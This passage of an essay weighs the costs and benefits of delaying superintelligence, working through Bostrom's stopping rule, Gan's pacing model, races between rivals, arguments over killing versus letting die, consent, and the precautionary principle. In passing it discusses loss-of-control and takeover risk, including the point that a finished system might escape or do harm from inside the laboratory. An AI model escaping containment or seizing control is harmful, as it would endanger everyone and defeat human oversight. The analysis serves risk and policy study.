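Bostrom sets m, the annual death rate, at a constant 1/40, which gives a life expectancy of 40 years. If the risk is 20 per cent, it must fall by 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or about 1.9 percentage points a year, for waiting to be worthwhile. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the risk at first falls slightly faster than that, and the best wait is about eight months. If the risk instead starts at 50 per cent, the best wait is about nine years.

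Both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best wait is zero if safety work removes only 1 per cent of the remaining risk a year, because waiting achieves so little. If it removes 90 per cent a year, the wait is less than two years, because the work is soon done. The longest waits come in between. (If the risk is extreme and never falls, the best choice is never to launch.)

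The 1,400-year figure matters less here than in the choice between now and never, since doubling it changes the required fall by less than 0.04 points. But the urgency still depends on expecting centuries of extra life. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years, the required fall at 20 per cent risk would be 0.3 points instead of 1.9.

### Discounting and risk aversion

Some people care less about a year of life the further off it is. Bostrom's middle case discounts future years at 3 per cent a year. At that rate, the 1,400 years of life after a successful launch are worth 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years of ordinary life are worth 18. Discounting therefore reduces the value of life after a successful launch from 35 times that of ordinary life to less than twice, so people should wait longer for better odds of success.

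The effect reverses if life after the launch is much better than life now, because impatient people then dislike waiting for it. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year and a year of life after the launch is worth two years of life now, discounting at 3 per cent raises the risk at which people should stop waiting from 19 to 25 per cent. At these rates of safety progress and discounting, they should still wait if the risk is above 34 per cent, however good life after the launch would be, because another year of safety work improves their chance of reaching it.

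Risk aversion favours waiting. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this by raising a person's discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, a typical value from research in health economics. Doubling those years then makes them only 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would want at least a 60 per cent chance of winning before accepting such a gamble. Bostrom finds that this lengthens the best delays but doesn't change the overall pattern of results. However, such curves are estimated from choices about ordinary lifespans, and no one knows whether they also describe how people value centuries.

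### Which death rate belongs in the rule?

Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.76 per cent of humanity, which is less than a third of the 2.5 per cent rate in his formula. Both rates are consistent with people having an average of 40 years left to live. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged, so few will die next year and many will die decades from now. A constant rate of 2.5 per cent gives the right average but puts too many deaths in the early years.

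This makes a large difference to timing but none to the choice between now and never, which depends only on the total years people have left. The stopping rule can also be derived for a death rate that changes over time, and m is then the rate in the year under consideration. At 20 per cent risk and today's death rate, the required fall is 0.0076 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or about 0.5 percentage points a year instead of 1.9.

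The table applies Bostrom's formulas to both death rates, a check he did not make himself. It assumes that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Best wait before launch | 2.5% die a year, risk starts at 20% | 2.5% die a year, risk starts at 50% | 0.76% die a year, risk starts at 20% | 0.76% die a year, risk starts at 50% |
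|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting years of life only | 8 months | 9 years | 11 years | 20 years |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11 years | 14 years | 22 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | None | 7 years | 2.4 years | 11 years |
| Risk aversion | 1 year | 8 years | 5 years | 13 years |

The longest waits in the last two columns are somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. If the rate averaged 1 per cent, the 11 years in the first row would fall to about nine, which is still many times longer than eight months.

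Bostrom's appendices don't settle the matter, because they keep the death rate at 1/40 until the system exists and vary it only afterwards, doubling it to 1/20 or lowering it to 1/1,400. The lower rate is well below today's, but it lengthens the best pause only modestly when people discount at 3 per cent. This is some reassurance that his advice about a short final pause would hold at a lower death rate. But at that discount rate, and with 0.76 per cent of people dying each year, impatience adds about four times as much to the loss from waiting as death does. Someone who objects to delay because it kills people can't rely on that result, since most of the loss comes from postponing a better life.

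One percentage point of extinction risk equals about 82 million expected deaths, more than the 62 million people who die in a year. So if a year's delay lowers the risk by a full point, it saves more of the people alive today than die because of it, even if a launch would have stopped every death immediately. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two of safety work would greatly reduce the risk. From a starting risk of 20 per cent, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 19 per cent at today's death rate, or 16 per cent at Bostrom's. Anthropic's six-week delay would need to lower the risk by only 0.06 points, assuming it put off superintelligence by a full six weeks.

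All of these calculations add up everyone's life-years and leave out who has agreed to the gamble and who would bear most of the risk. They also treat death as the worst outcome. If a failed launch could leave people alive in conditions worse than death, the acceptable risk would be lower. On the other hand, a hostile superintelligence might not kill everyone, so Bostrom suggests reading P as the expected share of people who die, which would allow a higher chance of failure.

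### A pause once the system exists

The calculations so far assume that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks that safety work would go much faster once researchers had the finished system to study, because they could probe it under controlled conditions, adjust it and use its abilities to speed up their research. They would solve the easiest problems first, so he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps a year of fairly rapid progress, and slower work after that. In his scenarios, the risk first falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent, then 25 per cent, then 5 or 10 per cent, and finally 2 per cent.

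The stopping rule shows why this favours a short pause. With Bostrom's death rate, a 3 per cent discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, waiting is worthwhile at any risk above about 3 per cent while safety work removes risk at 70 per cent a year. That threshold rises to 12 per cent when safety work removes risk at 25 per cent a year, and to 37 per cent when it does so at 5 per cent a year. Someone who began the pause with a risk of 30 per cent would therefore wait through the rapid phase and launch by the time progress had slowed to 5 per cent a year. In Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause often lasts some months or a few years.

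Time is therefore worth more after the system exists than before, and in some of Bostrom's scenarios people should develop it faster so that they can pause once they have it. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario where the system would normally be ready in five years, the best plan is to speed up development and launch after 1.3 years.

A pause also gives time for tests. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the new system is. Its risk could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, each equally likely, so the average is 50. Researchers test the system each time their work has removed another fifth of the risk, and it fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test the average risk is down to 40 per cent. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives 24 per cent if the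 system passes and 64 per cent if it fails. The best plan is to launch early after a run of passes and wait after failures. This is a simple case of option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists have built related models of adoption in which society learns about a technology's harms. Bostrom adds that tests have this value only if the people in charge will act on a failure.

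The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That description fits the scenarios in which people should hurry towards the system, but it fits the stopping rule less well, since the rule calls for years of waiting at a risk of 50 per cent even with Bostrom's high death rate. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

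### Counting future generations

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which took an impersonal perspective, counting all the people who might ever live. Every year of delay wastes an enormous number of possible lives, since humanity could one day spread far beyond the Earth. But the future could last for billions of years, so even a long delay would lose only a tiny part of it, whereas extinction would lose everything. Bostrom argued that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If the future lasts a billion years, for example, one per cent of it is ten million years.

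The stopping rule can show the same contrast on a human timescale. If only humanity's survival matters, individual deaths no longer count, and m becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI wipes humanity out. Suppose that this chance is 0.1 per cent and that safety work removes a tenth of the AI risk each year. Humanity should then wait until the AI risk is below 1 per cent, which takes about 29 years if it starts at 20 per cent. The AI Futures Project's call for many years of slowdown makes sense if the aim is a risk that small. People who care only about those now alive would stop waiting much sooner.

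Many people care about both. Bostrom thinks that the wish to protect one's children and grandchildren is roughly cancelled out by concern for parents and grandparents. But nothing offsets a wish that humanity should continue, and he leaves that wish out of the calculation. Even a modest concern of this kind would justify a much longer delay. In the first row of the table, which uses Bostrom's death rate and a starting risk of 20 per cent, people who care only about their own years would wait eight months. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait 11 years, and the risk would fall to about 6 per cent.

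### Risking extinction for growth

The economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept for the sake of higher incomes. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, published in 2024, a planner decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant chance of extinction each year. Let g be the extra growth, δ the yearly chance of extinction, and v the value of a year of life as a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. Another year of running the AI is worthwhile while:

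g > δ × v

As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so v rises until the planner switches the AI off. With growth of 10 per cent, a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent and a starting v of 6, the planner stops when v reaches 10. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, that takes 40 years, by which time incomes have grown about 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is one in three. If satisfaction levels off faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), the planner stops after four and a half years, with incomes up 57 per cent and an accumulated risk of 4 per cent.

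So the acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to people, and economists disagree about that. According to Bostrom's summary, the planner tolerates far more risk if AI also lowers death rates than if it only raises incomes. This is because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra spending does, and they can be compared directly with the lives at stake.

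Jones's simple model gives no reason to wait, because the yearly risk never falls. Later work added safety research to the model. Whether a slowdown is worthwhile then depends on how much that research reduces the risk, which neither Jones nor Bostrom claims to have measured.

### One pacing rule in numbers

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), focuses on safety research. Gan models a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, research into stronger AI and research into safety. The model runs from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task, which takes 18 months at full speed.

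The hazard rate in the model is the chance per month of an irreversible loss of control over AI, if it hasn't happened yet. It has two parts:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

State hazard is the danger of having an AI model of a given ability in the world, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Adding 0.69 to S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves both hazards. A company that advances at half the speed spends twice as long exposed to each AI model and still takes all the same steps. In this risk model, slowing down therefore lowers the total risk only if the company learns something useful about safety in the extra time.

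At full speed, the chance of catastrophe over the 18 months is 75 per cent. Gan compares this with a rule that makes the company spend the first 12 months putting all its computing power into safety and building no stronger models. Meanwhile its computing power quadruples. It can then repeat its original research schedule with an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and it spends the rest on safety. Every advance comes exactly a year late. The chance of catastrophe is then 2 per cent on Gan's main estimate of how productive safety research is, and 8 per cent if the research is only 69 per cent as productive as that.

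Under this rule, customers get nothing for two and a half years and then get the best models at full capacity, so over five years they lose 13 per cent of the value of the company's services. A gentler version has seven and a half months of learning, gives up 4.1 per cent of five-year services and leaves a risk of 8 per cent. It would be safe enough only if the main estimate is right. Gan measures services and doesn't convert them into deaths prevented, so none of these percentages measures lives lost to delay.

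Under Bostrom's rule, a year's delay must lower a 75 per cent risk by about 0.6 percentage points to benefit people now alive, assuming his higher death rate. Gan's rule lowers it by 67 points. Many forecasters think the starting risk is much smaller. Gan cites one group that puts the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. If the hazards are scaled down so that full speed carries a 5 per cent risk, Gan's rule lowers it to about 0.3 per cent. That fall of nearly five points is still about twice what Bostrom's rule requires at the lower starting risk.

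But the inputs, including the 75 per cent risk, are forecasters' judgments, most of them from the AI Futures Project, and Gan says they are not estimates. He derives the productivity of safety research from the project's view that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. He treats that regime as a 12-month pause and calculates how fast safety research must progress to produce that cut. The result is a fall of 8.3 per cent a month, or 64 per cent a year, in all later danger. His finding that a year of delay makes AI much safer therefore comes largely from the forecast he started with.

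The model also tests whether regulators can limit the combined hazard from the three leading companies to about 5 per cent a month without delaying any advance by more than a year. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as in the main estimate, no rule can do both, because there isn't enough time to learn how to stay within the hazard limit. Regulators would then have to accept more danger or a longer delay.

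Gan also disagrees with Bostrom about when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start, with research capacity moved to safety, cuts the risk from 75 to 15 per cent, and no later start does better. By the last weeks of development, a short pause of this kind raises the risk. Simply having the final model then carries a hazard of about 0.6 a month, which means a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe in a single month if safety work doesn't lower it. In Bostrom's model, a finished system poses no danger of takeover until people deploy it, so they can safely study it first.

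That difference matters more than the algebra. If researchers can contain the finished system, they can make good use of Bostrom's late pause. If the system can escape or do harm from inside the laboratory, they need to have done much of the safety work before they build it. Gan's case for pausing early is also weaker if later research is better. If safety work becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best pause starts after about nine months. It leaves a risk of 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause, so even then pausing immediately adds only three percentage points of risk.

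### How pauses can backfire

The most obvious problem with pausing alone is that rivals can catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of the next, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan accounts for this in his one-year limit but doesn't model what the rival does.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) does model it, with the same 18 months of full-speed development. The chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if the two sides race. The chance falls to 29 per cent if the leader pauses alone, works on safety and chooses the best moment, and to 6.7 per cent if both sides pause for 24 months and keep their word. When full-speed development takes 36 months, the three figures are 87, 49 and 26 per cent. These numbers depend on assumptions as uncertain as Gan's, but they suggest that a leader's pause can help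 even when the rival carries on, though a joint pause helps much more.

A joint pause gets harder to maintain as it goes on. Computing power keeps growing while AI systems don't improve, so either side could advance faster if it broke the agreement. In the same model, the time a rival needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to less than six after two years. Inspectors who could detect cheating in time at the start might therefore be too slow by the end.

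Fear of catastrophe may not keep the sides from racing either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models players who each decide when to deploy a powerful AI, where a disaster would hit them all equally. Because each player faces the same risk whether it or a rival deploys first, a larger risk deters nobody. A company that holds back still faces the disaster its rival might cause, and it loses the prize. The result is less discouraging if the leader's care makes the outcome safer, since the danger then depends on who goes first. But Bostrom's stopping rule describes the choice of a single decision-maker, and since none exists, a delay that would be good for everyone may not happen by itself.

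The loss from a pause also depends on competitors. If a company stops for two years and a competitor reaches the same point eight months after the company would have, patients wait only eight months for whatever the technology brings. Critics who multiply yearly deaths by the two-year pause therefore overstate the loss. Supporters of the pause can't count two years of safety work either, unless the competitor benefits from it.

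Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up part of its lead, because it needs no new regulator and ends when somebody catches up. He admits that such a pause would be short, since any lead today is a matter of months. A government moratorium could last longer, but an exemption for national security might push the work into the military, which would be less open and more interested in weapons. A worldwide ban would avoid that if inspectors could enforce it everywhere. But it would leave nowhere for development to continue, and the means of enforcing it could outlast its purpose and make governments more oppressive. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend their largest training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that the data centres are idle.

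Bostrom also warns that if a pause comes too early and nothing seems to happen, people may refuse another when they need it. If campaigners predict disaster and none comes, the public may stop listening. Badly written rules could burden useful applications without addressing the real dangers. A pause would also prolong the time in which people face the dangers of existing AI without help from better systems. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes are, so his list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. He mentions in passing that a failed campaign might still bring more money for safety research.

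Gan's model gives a rough estimate of one of these dangers, a slowdown in which nobody learns anything. If safety research is useless, limits that shift computing power from research to customers and safety, delaying the final system by a year, raise the chance of catastrophe in the model by 5.4 percentage points. Forcing the company to do its research with models 21 months out of date raises it by 16.8 points, because the company spends extra time with the most dangerous models. A regulator who isn't sure that safety research works should be wary of rules that mainly prolong the last stage of development.

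Some people also worry that a pause would create an overhang. Chips and methods would keep improving, so developers could make a sudden leap when the pause ended, with less chance to adapt along the way. But Gan finds that a fast restart can lower the risk. In his scenario, with useless safety research, a 12-month pause at the start reduces the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points because the company later passes through the dangerous stages more quickly. The same pause raises the chance if it begins after about month 13. This result assumes that each step is equally dangerous however quickly the company takes it. If a sudden leap is more dangerous than the same progress in small steps, as people who worry about an overhang believe, even the early pause could raise the risk.

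A pause might also never end. Each time the launch date arrives, people may postpone it again even though they still want to launch eventually, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. Or the people in charge may always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades, while the old and the sick die before the launch. Bostrom thinks that competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but that a single international body with broad discretion over the date might keep delaying. Such a body could guard against this by agreeing in advance which test results would end the pause, though he warns that sensible criteria are hard to specify precisely.

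## Whether delaying a benefit is killing

Bostrom's calculations count the people who die while waiting and the people a launch would kill in the same sum. Some opponents of a slowdown go further and accuse its supporters of killing those who wait. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) writes that any deceleration of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths the missing AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He expects AI to fix causes of death including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, but doesn't estimate how many lives are at stake.

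Fortune (2023) asked in reply whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and also asked about the lives that AI could end. The second question is harder for Andreessen. If it makes no moral difference how a death comes about, he must count deaths from a disastrous launch the same as deaths from delay, and calling the deaths from delay "murder" adds nothing to the comparison. Otherwise, he has to show that delaying a cure is like killing a patient rather than failing to rescue one.

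Murder in the ordinary sense is intentional, and supporters of a pause don't want anyone to die. They could still be killing, because people also kill without meaning to, and uncertainty about the deaths doesn't rule it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives the example of a poisoner who adds small doses to her victim's meals. If the victim dies, she has killed him, even if the poison had a 20 per cent chance of failing.

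### Failing to help, withdrawing help and blocking help

The philosopher James Rachels imagined two men, Smith and Jones. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Most people struggle to see a moral difference between the two men. Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Anyone who compares options only by counting deaths makes the same assumption.

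Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended the distinction as a claim about rights. On his view, a person's right not to be harmed is stronger than their right to be helped, so harming someone takes a much better reason than not helping them. But letting someone die for no good reason can be as bad as killing them. Quinn compared this with the police, who need less reason than a private citizen to enter someone's home but do at least as much wrong if they have none. Regulators therefore can't excuse a pointless delay by saying they only allowed the deaths. By Henry Miller's account, the FDA supervisor found the evidence for human insulin compelling but still refused to sign, and the reason for refusing was poor on any view.

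Stopping help that has already begun is harder to classify. A donor who phones her lawyer to cancel a regular payment to a starving child acts, but on one common reading she only lets the child die. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, proposed that withdrawing aid counts as killing if the aid was already working, complete and self-sustaining, and as letting die if it still needed further contributions from the person who withdrew it. On this account, the donor lets the child die because she had to keep paying for the aid to continue. A safety net below a burning building needs no further contribution once it is up, so a person who removes it from under someone who has jumped kills them.

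Blocking help means stopping somebody else from giving it. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs with AI, gave an example in an online discussion of Bostrom's paper. He argued that a gunman who stops a surgeon from saving your life harms you, and that a government that forces AI companies to hold back medical breakthroughs harms patients in the same way. He doesn't say this of people who merely choose not to advance medicine themselves. Andreessen's phrase "any deceleration" would also cover those people and Anthropic's decision to put off its own training run.

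The surgeon example is persuasive because the gunman has no good reason to stop the surgeon, not because he uses force. The state also uses force to stop unlicensed surgeons, some of whose patients might have lived, and few people object, because most patients can't tell a competent surgeon from a fraud. Philosophers disagree about how bad it is to block a rescue. On one view, it counts as doing harm, as killing does, but is morally no worse than letting someone die. So Barnett could be right that a pause does harm without having shown that it is as bad as killing.

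### Road permits, drug approvals and AI pauses

A drug approval rule comes closest to Barnett's gunman, because the law forbids a sale that both the company and the patient want. If the drug is dangerous, the harm falls mainly on the patient, who may have weighed the risk and have no other treatment. Defenders of the rule reply that sick people often can't judge a drug, as the buyers of Banbar couldn't. This argument is weakest for well-informed patients who are dying.

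Whether the FDA keeps a drug from patients by acting or by failing to act depends on how Congress writes the law. Before 1962 the agency had to refuse a drug to keep it from patients, but now it can keep it from them just by not approving it. Patients are no better off in the second case, and it would be odd if the agency were much less to blame.

Under another test, an agent kills a victim who would have lived if the agent had never existed. By that test the FDA kills patients who die waiting for a drug, since they could have bought it if there were no agency. But the test gives the wrong answer in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a new king who refuses food to his starving younger brother. Had the king never existed, his brother would have inherited the throne and lived, so the test counts the king as killing him, although he only lets him die. The essay *Shouldn’t it matter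 to the victim?* mentions a similar difficulty for people who comment on grant applications that would have succeeded without them.

A road permit differs from drug approval because the vehicle can kill people who never chose to ride in it. Officials who refuse a permit block a company's offer of help, but they may also be protecting pedestrians, like a police officer who stops a stranger from driving an injured person to hospital at twice the speed limit. Banning a fleet that already prevents crashes is more like taking away a safety net, because the protection is working and needs little from the state except the use of its roads. Senator Hawley's proposed ban is therefore harder to defend than refusing a first permit.

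If killing is worse than letting die, testing on public roads needs a larger, though perhaps still achievable, benefit to justify it. If each death in testing counts as much as ten deaths from delay, the tests in Templeton's example must make the mature fleet arrive about five weeks sooner, instead of four days.

A pause on AI development blocks help that is further from reaching patients. No company has a superintelligence ready to cure anyone, and even with one, researchers would have to find the cures, test them and persuade health services to pay for them. The aid is neither working nor complete, so McMahan's test gives little support for calling a pause a killing. Unlike the gunman who stops the surgeon, a pause would also hold back something that might kill the same patients.

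### Whether a lost benefit is a harm

A critic in the same discussion answered Barnett by separating costs from harms. People who miss a possible cure bear a cost, but on this view a regulator hasn't harmed them, because they had no claim to the cure. Cancer patients can sue a factory whose emissions gave them the disease, but not a scientist who retired a year before she would have discovered the cure, or an agency that refused her a grant. Somebody who forces her to retire harms her, but not everyone her work would have helped. A patient can sue a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation, even though nobody used force.

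Barnett replied that lawsuits were beside the point. If he gets cancer and somebody blocks the cure, he said, he dies regardless of what the act is called. The critic then conceded that anyone who dies suffers a harm, but maintained that most people would blame the disease. The critic worried that the word "harm" shifts the burden of proof. People demand stronger justification for a policy that harms than for one that fails to prevent harm, so calling regulation a harm counts against it before anyone has weighed its benefits. The critic preferred to say, as Bostrom does, that regulation has a cost in lives, but admitted that even this wording treats fast development as the default.

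McMahan himself found Barnett's point persuasive to some degree, because he found it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than a whole life. But the point applies to every victim, whether they are killed by a failed launch or die waiting for a cure.

The critic's argument also has a gap, because Barnett only needs to claim that patients are entitled to buy a cure from a willing seller, not that they are entitled to the cure itself. That is easier to defend than a claim on other people's work. (The critic also made an exception for research that taxpayers have already paid for, which would cover a good deal of medicine.) But people lose the freedom to trade when the trade endangers others, and the two sides disagree about whether AI development does. Barnett admits that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. He also rejects the argument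 that the interests of future generations would justify delay even if the risk were low, because the eight billion people now alive would then count for almost nothing.

He has suggested elsewhere that setting medicine back by a decade could contribute to the early deaths of about a billion people alive today. At the present rate of 62 million a year, only 620 million people die of all causes in ten years. The total could reach a billion only if death rates rose as the population aged and the delay held back cures for almost everything that kills people.

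### Risks that nobody agreed to

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient with advanced heart disease may die on the operating table, but can expect to live only months without the operation. The comparison leaves out consent. A heart patient decides for himself whether to take the risk, whereas whoever launches a superintelligence would impose it on eight billion people, most of whom have decades to live and hardly any of whom have agreed.

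Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should try to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes. The jump carries a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, and the family would refuse. Häggström observes that the driver at least asks, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked almost nobody for permission to risk their lives. He admits that AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, so the example is little help in deciding how much risk to accept. He also warns against judging each release on its own, because if every new model carried a 2 per cent chance of extinction, the total risk would pass one half after 35 releases.

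The medical rule of informed consent doesn't fit such decisions well. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who pointed out that hardly any large project would go ahead if everyone affected could veto it. Without a veto, people would have no way to opt out, so Hansson thought it wrong to speak of informed consent. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he says the minimum is consent from a solid majority of the world's population, and he takes Bostrom's silence about consent as a sign of elitism.

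A majority is a more reasonable demand than unanimity, but there is no world election to obtain one, and nearly a third of humanity is under 18. People dying of cancer haven't consented to wait, either. Asking for consent only from those who would bear the risk of a launch assumes that not building superintelligence is the proper default. Häggström could defend that default by saying that people need permission to endanger others but not to leave them as they are. This argument works well against a company that wants to launch, but less well in defense of a government that stops others from helping, since it isn't simply leaving people as they are.

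Pedestrians have not consented to either robotaxis or human drivers. They put up with traffic because they benefit from it and because the risk is spread widely. Waymo's injury record suggests that its robotaxis are much less likely to hit pedestrians than the cars they replace. If so, they lower a risk pedestrians already bear, and it is hard to see what pedestrians could object to. A vehicle that is only as safe as a human driver is harder to justify, because it would kill some people who would otherwise have lived, without reducing the total number of deaths. The philosopher Frances Kamm similarly argues that a bystander must not turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards five others, even though the number of deaths would be the same.

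### Killing 97 per cent

In Bostrom's simplest model, launching at once raises life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97 per cent. Another reader imagined someone who could give 3 per cent of humanity 1,400 years of life by killing everyone else. Average life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people have now, so the deal is worth taking under the model. Most people would find it monstrous, and choosing the survivors by lot or sparing whole families together wouldn't make it decent. The reader argued that launching with a 97 per cent risk of extinction is even worse, because the survivors in the thought experiment can at least have children and carry on much of what people value.

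Bostrom replied that the model shows when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that it leaves out fairness and people's dislike of gambling with their lives. He added that a lottery gives everyone an equal chance but leads to very unequal outcomes. He also thought there might be reasons to regard killing a random part of humanity differently from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences were equally good or bad.

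The reader answered that launching at high risk is also optimal in Bostrom's more careful models. In one, the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety work removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year. The best time to launch in that model is when the risk has fallen to 32 per cent. Launching then has the same expected death toll as killing about a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

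Bostrom's appeal to allowing progress applies to a government that declines to stop a company, but not to the company itself, which would be starting a catastrophe rather than allowing one. If nobody should equate a failed launch with mass killing because the developers only meant to help, supporters of a pause can say the same about deaths from delay.

The thought experiment has its own weakness, because killing by lottery requires somebody to intend the deaths. People accept small versions of the bargain when nobody intends the deaths. Health services vaccinate millions of people, usually with their consent, knowing that a vaccine may kill a few of them. The deal with 97 per cent dead may seem horrible mainly because of its scale, the intent behind it and the lack of consent. A dangerous launch would share the scale and the lack of consent.

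### Who gains from haste

The old and the sick gain most from an early launch, because they are least likely to live to see a late one. Bostrom's stopping rule can show how far people's interests diverge if m is one person's yearly chance of dying. Suppose that the risk is 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, so that it first falls by about two percentage points a year. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 5 per cent chance of dying within the year. The falls in risk that would make another year's wait worthwhile are:

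80-year-old: 0.05 × 0.8 − 0.0007 ≈ 3.9 percentage points

healthy 20-year-old: 0.0007 × 0.8 − 0.0007 ≈ −0.01 percentage points

The 80-year-old should want an immediate launch, and would want one at any risk below about 32 per cent. The 20-year-old loses nothing at first by waiting. At typical death rates in rich countries, the 20-year-old would do best to wait more than 20 years, until the risk was below 2 per cent.

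Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain. People in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger. But he leaves aside who would receive the benefits. If new treatments were distributed as the Covid vaccines were, the poorest countries would get them last, while a failed launch would kill people there as soon as it killed people elsewhere.

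On the view that Bostrom calls "full cup", a person's life is complete at about 70 and further years add little. If this is right, the weighting favours a later launch, because the young have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects the view, partly because old people value the time they have left. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that life after 70 is worth having, but it doesn't show that an 80-year-old has as strong a claim as a child to be spared an early death.

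The young may also have other ways to live longer. Bostrom accepts that an anti-ageing treatment developed without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait, perhaps 50 years. One reader complained that he never estimates how likely such a treatment is, although it could change his conclusions more than many of the factors he models in detail.

The people who decide when to launch may have their own reasons to hurry. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Bostrom notes that participants in a successful launch might also gain a disproportionate share of the profit and glory. They would face the same risk of death as everyone else for a larger reward, so other people have good reason to want a say in the decision.

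## Irreversible harm and the case for precaution

Bostrom's stopping rule depends on an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Precautionary writers object to relying on such an estimate when the harm would be irreversible and nobody knows how likely it is. Some want whoever proposes a dangerous activity to prove that it is safe. Others would not accept any chance of total loss, however large the gain. Economists make a more limited case for caution, based on what society could learn before it commits itself.

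### Weak and strong precaution

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, uncertainty does not justify inaction. The usual source is the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not postpone cost-effective measures merely because the science is incomplete. Hardly anyone disputes this form, which leaves governments free to weigh a measure's expense and harms, including any lives lost to delay.

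The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on an activity's proponents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes an example, the Wingspread Statement of 1998, which calls for precaution whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. R Street accused Marchand of applying this form to automated vehicles.

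The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objected that the strong form of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against unproven risks forbids them all. The strong form isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage, as he notes in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*. In the dispute over beta blockers, Donald Kennedy's FDA feared that the drugs might cause tumours, while William Wardell thought that heart patients were dying for lack of them, and neither had proof. The strong form would have forbidden the agency either to approve the drugs or to hold them back. People who find a clear answer in the principle are usually considering only the new product's risks.

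Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the principle makes firms research the dangers of their products before anyone is harmed, and that it doesn't demand zero risk or ignore trade-offs. American drug law has worked this way since 1962, and the FDA still approves new drugs every year. So a burden of proof can give a definite answer if someone decides how much proof is enough, but the dispute over delay is largely about that amount. Montazerhodjat and Lo had to count both errors, approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones, to set it for drugs, and shifting the burden of proof doesn't remove the need for that count.

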